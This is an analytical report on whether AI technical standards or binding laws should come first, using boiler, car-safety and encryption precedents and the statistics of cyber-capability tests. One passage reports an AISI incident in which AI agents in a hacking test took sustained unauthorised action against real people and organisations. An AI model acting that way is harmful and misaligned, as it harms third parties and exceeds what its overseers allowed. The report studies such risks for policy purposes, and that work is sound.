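# Technical standards and binding law in AI regulation, and which should come first

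## Standards, laws and the order they come in

AI regulation uses both binding laws and technical standards. A binding law is a statute or regulation whose breach carries a legal penalty. A technical standard is a published document that sets out how to build, measure or test something, and it is voluntary unless a law makes it binding. In older industries, the two fit together closely. For example, a building code names a fire test for doors, a laboratory runs the test, and an inspector checks for the certificate. With AI, lawmakers have often imposed duties before anyone had agreed on how to test for compliance, and specialists disagree about whether they should have waited.

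Lawmakers often require companies to test their AI models for dangerous capabilities. A company that wants to comply has to decide which capabilities count (such as helping to make a pathogen or break into a computer network), what tasks to set, whether the model may use software tools, how many attempts it gets and who marks the answers. Small choices can change the results a great deal. *We need a Science of Evals*, which the AI testing organisation Apollo Research wrote around the start of 2024, cites an experiment in which slight changes to the formatting of the questions moved some models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The experiment used models from 2023, but the difficulty is general, and two companies could test the same model in good faith and report different results.

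It is also unsettled when models should be tested. In September 2026 Apollo Research argued that tests on the finished model miss problems that arise earlier in development, and that outside testers need the same access as employees. A score is of little use to a regulator until someone has set the level at which the company must act. Technical standards often don't set that level, so the law has to. *Role of Standards* (2024), a report by NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, explains that standards bodies hesitate to settle disputes about values, so they may publish a way of measuring a risk without setting the level at which it becomes unacceptable.

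### Evaluation, red teaming and alignment

An evaluation is a structured measurement of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In a more expensive kind, evaluators give the same task to people with and without access to the system and compare their results.

In red teaming, people or programs look for ways to make a system fail or cause harm, such as wording that gets a model to explain how to build a weapon. A red team reports the flaws it finds. If it finds none, the system may be sound, or the team may have stopped too early.

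Alignment is how far a system's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend, including when it is not being observed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as a propensity to act against human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A statute that only required companies to align their models would leave open whose intentions, values or norms count and how to test for alignment.

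Agreement on evaluation methods is furthest along for benchmarks, but even there it is recent. In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on draft benchmark practices. Its notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". That July, NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document on evaluation. The document excludes red teaming and refers readers to other sources for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools.

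### Who writes a standard

Most technical standards come from private bodies that work by consensus, meaning general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has more than 165 member bodies, one per country, and has adopted over 23,000 standards. *Introduction to Voluntary Codes and Standards* (Coglianese, 2022) describes the usual procedure, in which a committee of company engineers, academics, officials and other interested people drafts a text and votes on it. At ASTM International, one of the largest of these bodies, anyone who votes against a draft must give a technical reason in writing.

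ISO usually takes about three years to bring a standard from first proposal to publication, according to NTIA, whereas a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) seldom remains one for a year. Standards are also expensive to buy. NTIA calculated that the ISO and engineering standards people had cited to it would together cost more than $1,700. Coglianese also points to the risk of capture, in which companies turn the rules to their own advantage, because businesses supply much of the expertise and control many of the decisions.

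Europe has a more official version of the same system. The European Commission asks two recognised bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards to support a particular law. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards for AI.

Governments also run their own institutes, such as NIST, which is part of the US Commerce Department and has no regulatory power. *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2025) recounts how Congress told the agency in 1965 to develop uniform federal standards for data-processing equipment. A standard took three years on average if NIST worked alone and five if it worked with an outside group. After a decade it had published only 27, most of them on simple matters such as magnetic tape or numerical codes for counties. For cybersecurity and AI, NIST has turned to voluntary risk-management frameworks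 that tolerate a wide range of practices, and Choi argues that these are not standards in the ordinary sense. A recent NIST draft, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), gives this argument some support, because it offers organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations instead of a single test for everyone.

Industry groups also write guidance. The Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies support, says one of its priorities is to identify best practices for safety and security.

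### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

The most direct way to turn a private standard into law is to cite it in a regulation. When a US agency does this, the standard becomes law even if the regulation doesn't reproduce its text. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. In *Integrating Technical Standards into Federal Regulations*, Contreras (2019) connects the practice to a federal policy that directs agencies to use private standards instead of government ones where practical. The standards body keeps its copyright, so people may have to pay to read a standard that is legally binding.

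Citation has a milder effect in European product law. A standard that the Commission requested and cites in the EU's Official Journal is a harmonised standard. A company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities treat the company as having met the legal requirements the standard covers. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) describes this as shifting the burden of evidence without changing the legal duty. A company may still prove compliance in another way, but few would want to, since experience with other products suggests that any alternative takes more time and money. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) makes this point about the standards now being prepared for the AI Act.

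A legislature can instead reward firms that follow a recognised standard by protecting them from liability, a provision called a safe harbour. Ohio enacted one in 2018. It gives a business that suffers a data breach a legal defence if its written security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, and the list of frameworks begins with NIST's documents. Kentucky and Indiana have a similar rule for products in general. Their courts presume that a product is not defective if it met the standards of its day, though the injured person may try to prove otherwise.

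Governments are also large customers. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing and buildings for the US federal government, publishes construction standards that only contractors who want its work have to follow. NIST now has an agreement with the agency to support evaluating AI systems during procurement.

The last route runs through the courts and doesn't require a legislator or official to choose a standard. In a negligence case, the court decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, and an industry standard is one piece of evidence about what reasonable people do. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which tugboats without radio receivers had missed a storm warning. Their owners argued that the industry did not customarily carry radios, but Judge Learned Hand found them negligent anyway, reasoning that a whole trade may lag behind in adopting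 a new device.

Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed a fairly small set of reported decisions and found that, across technologies, compliance with a standard almost never decides a case and a breach rarely does so alone. There are exceptions, such as when Nevada's supreme court approved an instruction that a jury must presume negligence if an elevator violated an industry safety code and the violation caused the injury. A recent suit over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot is more typical. Tesla wanted to cite an engineering standard that classifies levels of driving automation to show that its system required a driver's full attention. The judge let the jury hear about the standard, but the jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

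### Four possible orders

A government that wants companies to test their models can arrange the law and the test in at least four ways.

| Order | Who writes the test, and when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standards first | A standards body or research institute, before any law requires it | US railway builders agreed standards for couplers and brakes, which federal law later took up |
| Law first, with standards delegated | A standards body, at the government's request | The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems |
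| Law first, with disclosure | Each company, for itself | California's SB 53 |
| Law first, with enforcement | Regulators and courts, case by case | US lawsuits over Tesla's Autopilot |

Disclosure laws rely on the safety framework, a document in which a developer publishes which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. ARI, an American advocacy group, counts three US states that have enacted such laws. Under an enforcement-led regime, the legislature might write only a general duty, such as reasonable care or a ban on deceiving customers, and companies learn what it means from later investigations and judgments.

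These orders can overlap. Once several companies have published their methods, a committee can compare them and write a standard, and a court applying a vague legal duty will look for any existing standard. Still, the starting point matters to a company in the first few years, because it may have a standard to meet but no penalty for missing it, or face penalties under a law before there is a test for compliance.

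Hurwitz and Lu think that standards for older technologies mostly became legally binding late, after accidents had accumulated and practice had settled, and that today's effort to write formal AI standards so early is historically unusual. They acknowledge that this is an intuition and would need separate research.

### When a test is ready for law

Apollo Research bases its case for patience on the claim that most scientific and engineering fields mature in stages. Researchers in a nascent field have few agreed methods and spend their effort defining terms and trying things out, as aviation's pioneers did at the beginning of the twentieth century, when they were trying to get planes to fly reliably at all. As the field matures, companies, academics, auditors and officials informally agree on good practice, but their agreement is still too loose to support comprehensive laws. Apollo places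 aviation at this stage from about 1920 to 1950. A mature field has formal standards and statistical estimates of confidence, and everyone knows what follows from a given result. Apollo calls such a field "ready for law" and says aviation reached this stage in about 1960.

The proposal also lists what users of a mature evaluation should know: exactly what it measures, how much of the range of possible inputs it covers, and whether a second run gives the same result. Ideally, they would also get a statistical guarantee, such as a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of a bad outcome under normal use. When Apollo wrote the proposal, it judged tests for dangerous capabilities to be very far from this.

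The aviation dates fit the theory less neatly than they first seem to. The United States passed its Air Commerce Act in 1926, early in Apollo's middle period and more than thirty years before the field was supposedly ready. Apollo's wording allows this, since it rules out only comprehensive laws at that stage, but that means a legislature cannot use the cycle to judge how much law is too much.

Readers raised other doubts about *We need a science of evals* on the web forum LessWrong. An aircraft test has to show that a plane flies safely within known limits of temperature, pressure and speed. A test for dangerous capabilities often has to show that no user could elicit a certain behavior from the model with any prompt or tool, which is much harder. One commenter doubted that policy needs such proof, because a single convincing demonstration of danger might be enough to act on, and governments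 make policy about new viruses even though biology offers few strict bounds. Apollo replied that people will treat clean results as reassurance whatever the stated caveats, so testers need to know how much reassurance the results justify. That seems right, and it matters most for laws that let a company release a model once it has passed.

A milder version of the same idea is to choose the type of document by how mature the technology is. For new systems, *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recommends technical reports, which describe current methods and can guide later standards. Formal standards and certification would follow once people share an understanding of how to assess the systems.

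A working regime needs more than a test that is ready. In June 2025 the policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, divided the governance of frontier AI into the three parts named in the title. By standards Brundage means a detailed, agreed account of what counts as "safe and secure enough". This is broader than a technical standard because it includes the pass mark, and a standards body need not have published it. Incentives are a company's reasons to comply. Brundage prefers federal fines, but also lists government purchasing rules, insurers' terms, investors' checks and consumer choice. Evidence is whatever lets outsiders believe a company's claim to comply: published results, assessment by independent parties, and protection for employees who report violations.

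Evidence also needs its own standards. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that the rules for how companies should work with outside assessors were still at an early stage. They also found that developers had substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that used confidential information. Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance for audits and judged the top two not yet feasible.

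Brundage's scheme lists components but doesn't set their order. A government that starts with standards has a written test but must then give companies a reason to use it. If it legislates first, the penalty is in place, but it still needs a test good enough to base the penalty on. A disclosure law starts by collecting evidence of what companies already do. Governments have tried all three approaches on AI. The questions for each are whether a usable test existed by the time the duty took effect, who had written it, and whether companies behaved differently as a result.

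## Steam boilers, car safety and encryption as precedents

### Steam boilers

In the nineteenth century the United States passed two safety laws for steamboat boilers, the first without a technical test and the second with one. Boilers often burst on the western rivers, and in 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed about 60 people. Congress held off on regulating, but the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a society for applied science in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers exploded. Its researchers worked from 1831 to 1836, sometimes blowing up boilers in a quarry. They disproved several popular theories, including the theory that the water broke down into explosive hydrogen.

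In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151 people, and Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that year. The law required two inspections a year but gave inspectors no criteria. Their only pay for the job was a five-dollar fee from the boat owner for each inspection, and many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. A second law, in 1852, set up a federal inspection service at public expense. Its inspectors had to test each boiler once a year with water at one and a half times its working pressure, and the law capped working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch.

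Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimated the number of explosions per million miles travelled by passengers and crew. They found no measurable effect from the 1838 law. After the 1852 law, however, the explosion rate from 1853 to 1860 was a little over a third of what the earlier trend predicted. That law also required safety valves and licensed engineers, so the improvement can't all be credited to the pressure test, though Langlois and colleagues think the test mattered most.

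The fall has other possible explanations. The explosion rate had already dropped about tenfold between 1825 and 1852. Shortly before the second law, many boats adopted a pump that kept feeding water to the boiler while the boats were docked, which was when most explosions happened. In 1849 the government also printed 10,000 copies of a new report on explosions, with long extracts from the Franklin Institute's study, which originally had a print run of only 500.

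Langlois and colleagues suspect that federal research did more for safety than federal regulation, but this is a guess, because their statistics don't measure the effect of research. A lack of research is also a poor excuse for the 1838 law's failure to say how to inspect a boiler, since the institute had finished its experiments two years earlier and Congress had the research.

These laws left factory boilers to the states. Hartford Steam Boiler, a company that insured and inspected boilers, counted 170 explosions and 259 deaths across the country in 1880, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. Boiler makers lobbied for uniform inspection laws in five different years between 1890 and 1896. According to an old trade article in the archive Maritime History of the Great Lakes, they failed each time because legislators thought such a law would be a hardship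 for manufacturers.

On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and burned, and 58 people died. The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905) reports that an inspector had examined the inside of the boiler less than three months earlier and pronounced it safe. The likely cause was a crack hidden where two plates overlapped. Hartford, which published *The Locomotive*, had insured this boiler and so had an interest in calling the crack undetectable, but state inspectors and other insurers' experts told the inquest the same thing. The district attorney blamed whoever had devised this type of boiler. If no inspection could find the crack, the remedy was to regulate how manufacturers built boilers.

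Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907. J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) credits the society (ASME) with helping to overcome manufacturers' complaints of "needless government interference". A five-member state board published the detailed rules in 1908, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*. Ohio followed in 1911, a year after an explosion in Canton killed at least 15 people.

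Other states then wrote their own codes, and a manufacturer had to meet each state's code to sell there. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* quotes an official who had seen a boiler with 22 stamps, one for each state that had a standard.

ASME set up a committee in 1911 to write a uniform code. Edward Meier, who proposed it, was president of both ASME and a boiler company, and the committee's chairman, John Stevens, had served on the Massachusetts board. The first edition, published in spring 1915, ran to 114 small pages. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* describes resistance from boiler makers, who disliked the limits on steam pressure, and from railway managers, who wanted different inspection rules. One Philadelphia engineer accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company.

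States could adopt the ASME code instead of writing their own. According to Cook's *A Century as a Jurisdiction*, California made the code part of its safety orders from 1917 and printed the whole text. The 1925 orders only referred to the code, whose main sections cost $1.30. By 1921, at least seven states applied it to new boilers, while Massachusetts kept its own rules. State inspectors had by then formed a National Board to enforce the code uniformly. ASME reports that 49 states had adopted parts of it by law by the early 2000s.

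The number of explosions the code prevented is harder to estimate. Cook puts violent explosions at 300 to 400 a year in the early 1900s, but later figures count different things. The National Board recorded 2,087 "incidents" in 1996, including many failures short of an explosion. Insurers were also finding dangerous boilers independently of the code. Hartford's inspectors had reported more than 600,000 dangerous defects by 1920. Factories were switching to purchased electricity in the same years, and welding later replaced riveted seams like the one that failed in Brockton.

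The closest parallel with AI is the patchwork of state laws. Once several states had boiler rules, companies that had resisted regulation came to want a single standard. The Massachusetts law gave the engineers an experienced chairman and a text to start from. The Brockton boiler had passed an inspection that could not have found its crack, which is also a warning about any test that certifies a product as safe.

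The engineering was much easier, though. Everyone agreed on how to measure pressure and could tell when a boiler had burst. An inspector could test a boiler above its normal load to leave a margin of safety, but nobody knows how to do the equivalent for an AI model's behaviour. Boiler design also changed slowly. Langlois and colleagues cite a historian's judgment that the design of the western steamboat engine had settled by the end of the 1830s, more than a decade before the successful law. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) attributes the slow arrival of AI standards partly to how fast the technology changes, since a standard tied to one design may not be useful for long.

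### Car safety and the crash-test dummy

Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in September 1966 and gave the government until the end of January 1967 to issue the first federal standards. Officials had to base them on existing standards, both because the act required it and because they had less than five months. They could draw on the recommended practices of the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) and on the safety specifications that the General Services Administration had written for cars the government bought. The law came first, but the standards followed quickly because engineers had already worked out much of their content.

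One of these first standards, number 208, required seat belts, and nobody objected. But only about 20 to 30 per cent of occupants wore lap belts, and 1 to 5 per cent wore lap and shoulder belts together. In 1970 the federal road safety agency therefore adopted a rule requiring passive restraints, which protect people without any action on their part. The main candidate was the airbag, then still in development. The rule specified crash tests without naming a device. A car had to protect a dummy in these tests, which included a head-on crash into a barrier at 30 miles an hour, and the forces recorded by instruments inside the dummy had to stay within set limits.

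Several carmakers sued. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ruled that the agency could require safety technology that manufacturers had not yet developed. But it found the test unlawful because the 1966 act required standards to be "stated in objective terms". The court took this to mean that a test must give identical results under identical conditions, follow a rational procedure and rely on instruments instead of people's opinions.

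The dummy failed this requirement. The agency had specified one built to an SAE document, J963, which allowed the neck to be anywhere from very stiff to very flexible, and the neck's stiffness affected the forces on the head. The document also left too much freedom in how the head and chest were built. Two laboratories could each build a dummy that met the specification, crash the same model of car and get different results. SAE's own subcommittee had pointed out that the document described a research tool and could serve only as a guide.

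The agency admitted the problem but replied that the dummy was the best available, that better specifications would follow, and that it would not penalise a company if the dummies explained why the company's results differed from the agency's. The Sixth Circuit called this assurance "illusory", because officials would still have to judge what had caused the difference. The court concluded that the government can make companies invent a safety device, but cannot make them invent the device for measuring it at the same time. It struck out the dummy specification and ordered the agency to delay passive restraints until a reasonable time after it had issued a better one.

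Judge William Miller dissented from this part of the decision. He read "objective" to mean only "measurable" and argued that the requirement applied to the limits on injury, not to the equipment for checking them. On this view, the agency could set the limits first and have the industry help develop the test. Miller also warned that the majority was indefinitely postponing a device that could save many lives.

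The agency specified a new dummy in August 1973, eight months after the ruling. Passive restraints took far longer, mostly for political reasons. As an interim measure, the 1972 version of the rule had allowed carmakers to fit belts with a device that stopped the engine from starting until people in the front seats buckled up. Belt use rose briefly, but drivers were furious, and Congress banned the device in 1974.

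In 1976 one transportation secretary found passive restraints feasible but feared public resistance and proposed a trial of up to 500,000 cars. The next secretary ordered them for all new cars by the 1984 model year. The D.C. Circuit upheld that order in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation* (1979), which recounts both decisions. The Reagan administration cancelled the order in 1981, and the Supreme Court found the cancellation unlawful two years later. Airbags became compulsory in all new cars only in the late 1990s, and the missing test explains less than a year of that delay.

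The Chrysler ruling interprets one word in one statute, so it doesn't stop a legislature from writing a vaguer law on AI. The unfairness the court described could still arise if a regulator penalised a developer because they had tested the same model differently. The SAE document at least fixed the dummy's size, shape and mass, which is more detail than many AI testing duties contain. In early 2024 the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional made a similar comparison with the federal brake standard, which requires a light vehicle to make five stops in a row from 60 miles an hour at a set rate of deceleration. It argued that nobody yet knew enough about AI models to write such a rule for them.

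Fixing the dummy was also a fairly narrow problem. Engineers could specify the stiffness of its neck and check that laboratories then got matching results. The court left open whether the dummy predicted injuries to real people, but researchers could study that too, because they had plenty of real crashes to compare it with. But there are few or no real cases of the worst AI harms to check a test against.

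### The insurers' institute as a model

American insurers also put pressure on carmakers. In 1959 they founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which now crash-tests cars and publishes ratings that buyers can understand. *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium* (Frazier, 2023) proposes a similar body for AI. It would develop tests, run them on new models and publish the results, but it would have no power to regulate. Frazier's slogan is "information before regulation". The hope is that good public measurements would change how companies and customers behave, and give lawmakers reliable evidence to use later.

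The institute has two features that would be useful for AI. It changes its tests when carmakers learn to do well on them or when new features bring new dangers, so a high rating keeps some meaning. It is also funded by insurers, who want fewer crashes because they pay for them. Frazier says this independence has helped the institute challenge both carmakers and regulators. In 1972, for example, when carmakers advertised their new models as safer, the institute showed that those models cost more to repair than the previous year's after the same tests.

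An AI version would be hard to fund the same way. Car insurers have claims from a vast number of accidents, whereas Frazier described AI insurers as a market that might form one day. The proposal's alternatives are a trust financed by the largest AI companies, like the one that funds Meta's Oversight Board, or a guaranteed share of public money outside the normal budget process. With a trust, the companies would be paying for their own scrutiny, though at arm's length. Hiring would also be difficult, because the people best able to design the tests can earn far more at the AI companies.

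Frazier concedes that car crashes are immediate and visible and that the public understands their causes, while some harms from AI may build up over years and puzzle even experts. Outside testers also have less access to AI models than to cars. The institute can buy a car from a dealer and wreck it without asking the manufacturer. An outside tester can buy access to a released AI model, but needs the developer's consent to examine one before release or to look inside it.

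The history also doesn't quite support putting measurement before law. The institute began its crash ratings in 1995, almost thirty years after Congress passed the 1966 act and long after regulators had settled on a proper crash-test dummy. Its ratings push carmakers beyond a legal minimum that was already in place. An AI consortium founded today would have much less law and established testing to build on.

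### Open and closed encryption standards

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the clearest success for developing a standard in the open and then making it binding. By the 1990s the US government needed to replace its 1977 encryption standard because computers were becoming fast enough to try all of its roughly 72 quadrillion possible 56-bit keys. In 1998 a civil liberties group used a machine that cost less than $250,000 to find a key in under three days.

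NIST announced in January 1997 that it wanted a successor and asked the public what the requirements should be. It issued the formal call that September. A candidate had to encrypt data in 128-bit blocks, support keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, and be free for anyone in the world to use. Entrants also had to submit a full specification, working code and their own analysis of how someone might attack the design.

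NIST accepted 15 candidates in August 1998 and invited anyone to try to break them. The entrants were among the world's best codebreakers and had a strong incentive to find flaws in their rivals' work. At the first conference, cryptographers found a serious weakness in Deutsche Telekom's entry on the day of its presentation. Others measured how fast each candidate ran on machines ranging from large computers to smart cards. After a second conference in Rome, NIST chose five finalists in August 1999, which researchers attacked for most of another year.

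In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, a cipher by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Nobody had found a practical attack on any of the finalists, so NIST based its decision largely on speed and flexibility, and it published a long report explaining the choice. After another round of comments, the Commerce Department approved the cipher as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001. Federal agencies that encrypt sensitive unclassified information must use an approved method, and AES became one. Companies around the world adopted it voluntarily, and in 2003 the National Security Agency (NSA) also allowed its use for classified information.

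The process took almost five years, about as long as Choi reports for the standards that NIST wrote with outside groups in the 1960s and 1970s. The government could wait because agencies already had an approved method to use in the meantime, and the legal provision for adopting the new one was already in place.

Another NIST standard turned out much worse. In 2006 the agency published a set of approved random number generators, which encryption software uses to make secret keys. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It relied on two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, and the standard didn't show how the NSA had chosen them.

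The generator keeps a secret number, *s*. In each round it multiplies Q by *s* and publishes most of one coordinate of the result as its random output. It also multiplies P by *s*, and a coordinate of that result becomes the next secret number. Anyone who knows a number *e* for which P = *e*Q can try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing part of the output and recover the point *s*Q. Multiplying that point by *e* gives *s*P, which reveals the next secret number and everything the generator will produce afterwards. Finding *e* from P and Q alone is thought to be infeasible, but whoever picks the points can easily choose *e* first.

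Two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, explained this in a short conference talk in August 2007. They didn't accuse anyone of planting the weakness, and NIST kept the generator in its standard. In September 2013 newspapers reported on leaked documents describing NSA efforts to weaken encryption standards. Within days NIST advised people to stop using the generator, and in 2014 it removed the generator from the draft of its revised standard. That year a panel of outside experts told NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it would depend less on the NSA.

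NIST published drafts and took comments for both AES and Dual_EC_DRBG, so consultation wasn't enough to prevent the failure of Dual_EC_DRBG. The AES competition had rival designs and people with a strong motive to attack them, and NIST published its reason for the final choice. With Dual_EC_DRBG, a single agency supplied the design and two numbers that outsiders had to take on trust, and NIST left it in place after researchers described the danger.

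The AES competition is also relevant to the dispute over how much a test must prove before a law can rely on it. No one has proved mathematically that AES is secure. The government approved it because many capable people who knew exactly how it worked had spent years trying to break it and failed. This process resembles red teaming more than a crash test, and it suggests that failed attacks can justify a binding standard if the attackers are good enough and their attempts are public.

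Cryptographers had some advantages that AI testers lack. A cipher is a short, fixed procedure that behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. Cryptographers also agree that a break is any method faster than trying every key. Researchers often find a theoretical break long before anyone could use it to read a message, so they get a warning. AI testers have no agreed equivalent of a break for most of the behaviour that worries lawmakers.

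Openness creates a problem for AI tests that it didn't create for AES. Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows the design, so publishing a good cipher doesn't weaken it. If an evaluator publishes the tasks in an AI test, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident, which makes the scores much less informative. Tasks about weapons may also be dangerous to publish. Some AI tests will therefore have to stay secret, as the US government's classified benchmarks do, and outsiders will have to trust the people who wrote them.

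## Whether AI tests are ready to be written into law

Suppose a legislature required extra safeguards for any model that solves at least half of a set of cyberattack tasks. Although the threshold looks precise, nobody could apply the rule until a standard made the choices that companies now make for themselves, including which threat the tasks represent and who runs the test. Hacking is relatively easy to test because a break-in either works or doesn't. The same questions would be harder to answer well for a rule about something vaguer, such as manipulating voters.

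### The threat and the tasks

If lawmakers are worried about amateurs using a model to attempt attacks beyond their own skill, the relevant measure is uplift, the difference the model makes to how well people do. If they are worried about a model breaking into a network by itself, it makes more sense to count the tasks it can solve. Guidance on measuring uplift is still in draft. NIST opened the first version of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SI stands for super intelligence) for comment on 24 November 2026, with a deadline in February 2027.

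The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models on short and long hacking tasks. In the short tasks, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a single system. In the long ones, called cyber ranges, it has to work through a simulated company network step by step. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that these networks are small and undefended, and that the model starts with a foothold inside. So a high score doesn't show that the model could successfully attack a company with alarms and a security team.

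The difficulty of the tasks affects when the imagined rule would apply as much as the percentage does. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed just over 10 per cent of apprentice-level hacking tasks in early 2024 and about half in 2025. The rule would have started to apply in 2025 if it had used those tasks, and later if it had used expert-level ones.

### Counting to half

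Say the standard has 40 tasks and a model solves 17 of them, or 42.5 per cent. That is below half, but the 40 tasks are only a sample of the attacks somebody could have chosen, and a different 40 would probably give a different score. Statisticians describe this uncertainty with a 95 per cent interval, which comes from a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. The usual approximation is:

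score ± 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of tasks)

For 17 out of 40, the square root is about 0.078, which gives a margin of about plus or minus 15 percentage points and an interval of roughly 27 to 58 per cent. The legal line is well inside that interval, so nobody can tell from this test which side the model is on. If the model solves 170 of 400 tasks, the score is the same but the interval shrinks to roughly 38 to 47 per cent, which puts the model below the line.

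With 40 tasks, any result from 15 to 25 is too uncertain to show whether the model is above or below half. The legislature would have to decide whether the company or the regulator bears the burden of proof, since statistics can't settle that. The company would need a result of 14 or lower to show that its model is below half, and the regulator would need at least 26 to show that it is above half.

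Real sets of hacking tasks are closer in size to 40 than to 400. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used an AISI set of 71 tasks. If a model solved 30 of them, the interval for its success rate would run from about 31 to 54 per cent, which still includes values on both sides of the line.

Running the same 40 tasks ten times averages out the luck of single attempts, but the sample is still only 40 tasks. A recent NIST report on statistics for AI tests separates the two problems. According to a summary by ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is an estimate for the wider population of similar questions. If the law were only about those 40 tasks, a score of 17 would be below half, though luck could still have affected it. A law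 about the ability to carry out cyberattacks needs the generalized figure and its wider interval. NIST tested a statistical method for this on 22 models and three benchmarks, and found that it often measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

The standard must also define "solves". Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of completing a task on each attempt, and an evaluator gives it five independent attempts. If the evaluator averages the results, the model will score 30 per cent of a point on average, but if one success is enough, it has an 83 per cent chance of a full point. Attackers can usually try again, so there's a good argument for counting any success, but that makes the same model look much more dangerous.

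### How better tools move the score

Evaluators usually limit how much work a model can do on a task by capping its tokens, the short pieces of text it reads and writes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that when the institute raised the cap to 50 million tokens, recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than evaluators typically allowed. AISI also gave the models a tool that condensed their earlier work so they could keep track of a long attack.

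Models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only after AISI raised the token cap from 10 million to 50 million. If the same thing happened under the imagined rule, the model would go from solving 17 of the 40 tasks to solving 20. That is exactly half, so it would need the extra safeguards. In the 400-task test, it would go from 170 to about 202, which would also require the safeguards. Even the larger test's result therefore applies to only one token budget.

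A larger token budget makes a big difference for the newest models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models have an 80% success rate on tasks that take a human expert roughly 2 hours, and that with 50 million, they have the same success rate on 14-hour tasks. But extra tokens don't help on every test. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

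A model's score can also depend on whether it gets feedback on its answers. McFadyen and colleagues tested models on seven benchmarks, and on five of them they let a model submit up to 999 answers to the same task. They told the model whether each answer was right in only one version of the experiment. Resubmitting raised scores on all five benchmarks, and the feedback helped most on some of them. An attacker normally finds out whether a break-in has worked, so it seems fair to tell the model in a hacking test. A law would still have to specify this, because a company could lower its model's score by withholding the feedback.

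Writing good tasks for a thorough test and finding out how difficult they are is harder than paying to run it. A run with 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average, so five attempts at each of 400 tasks would cost around $20,000. But AISI has timed human experts on just over a third of its short tasks and relies on estimates for the rest.

It's also unclear where the cap should be. The latest models scored even higher with more than 100 million tokens, and prices keep falling, so any number in a statute would soon be too low. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when extra tokens stop helping models complete harder tasks, but that work isn't finished.

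This freedom makes the choice of tester more important. A developer usually wants a high benchmark score, but under this rule it would want a low one, and the easiest way to get it is to test the model with few tokens and poor tools. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) cites research, including an experiment with polluting firms in India, as evidence that independent auditors report more truthfully. But an outside tester also needs good security. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute discovered on 28 July 2026 that agents in a routine hacking test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had given them access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. A standard would therefore need rules for the testing laboratory as well as for the test.

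### Tests that models outgrow

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. When ARC Prize, a non-profit, released the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted to the company's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, the best score rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford University's warning that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

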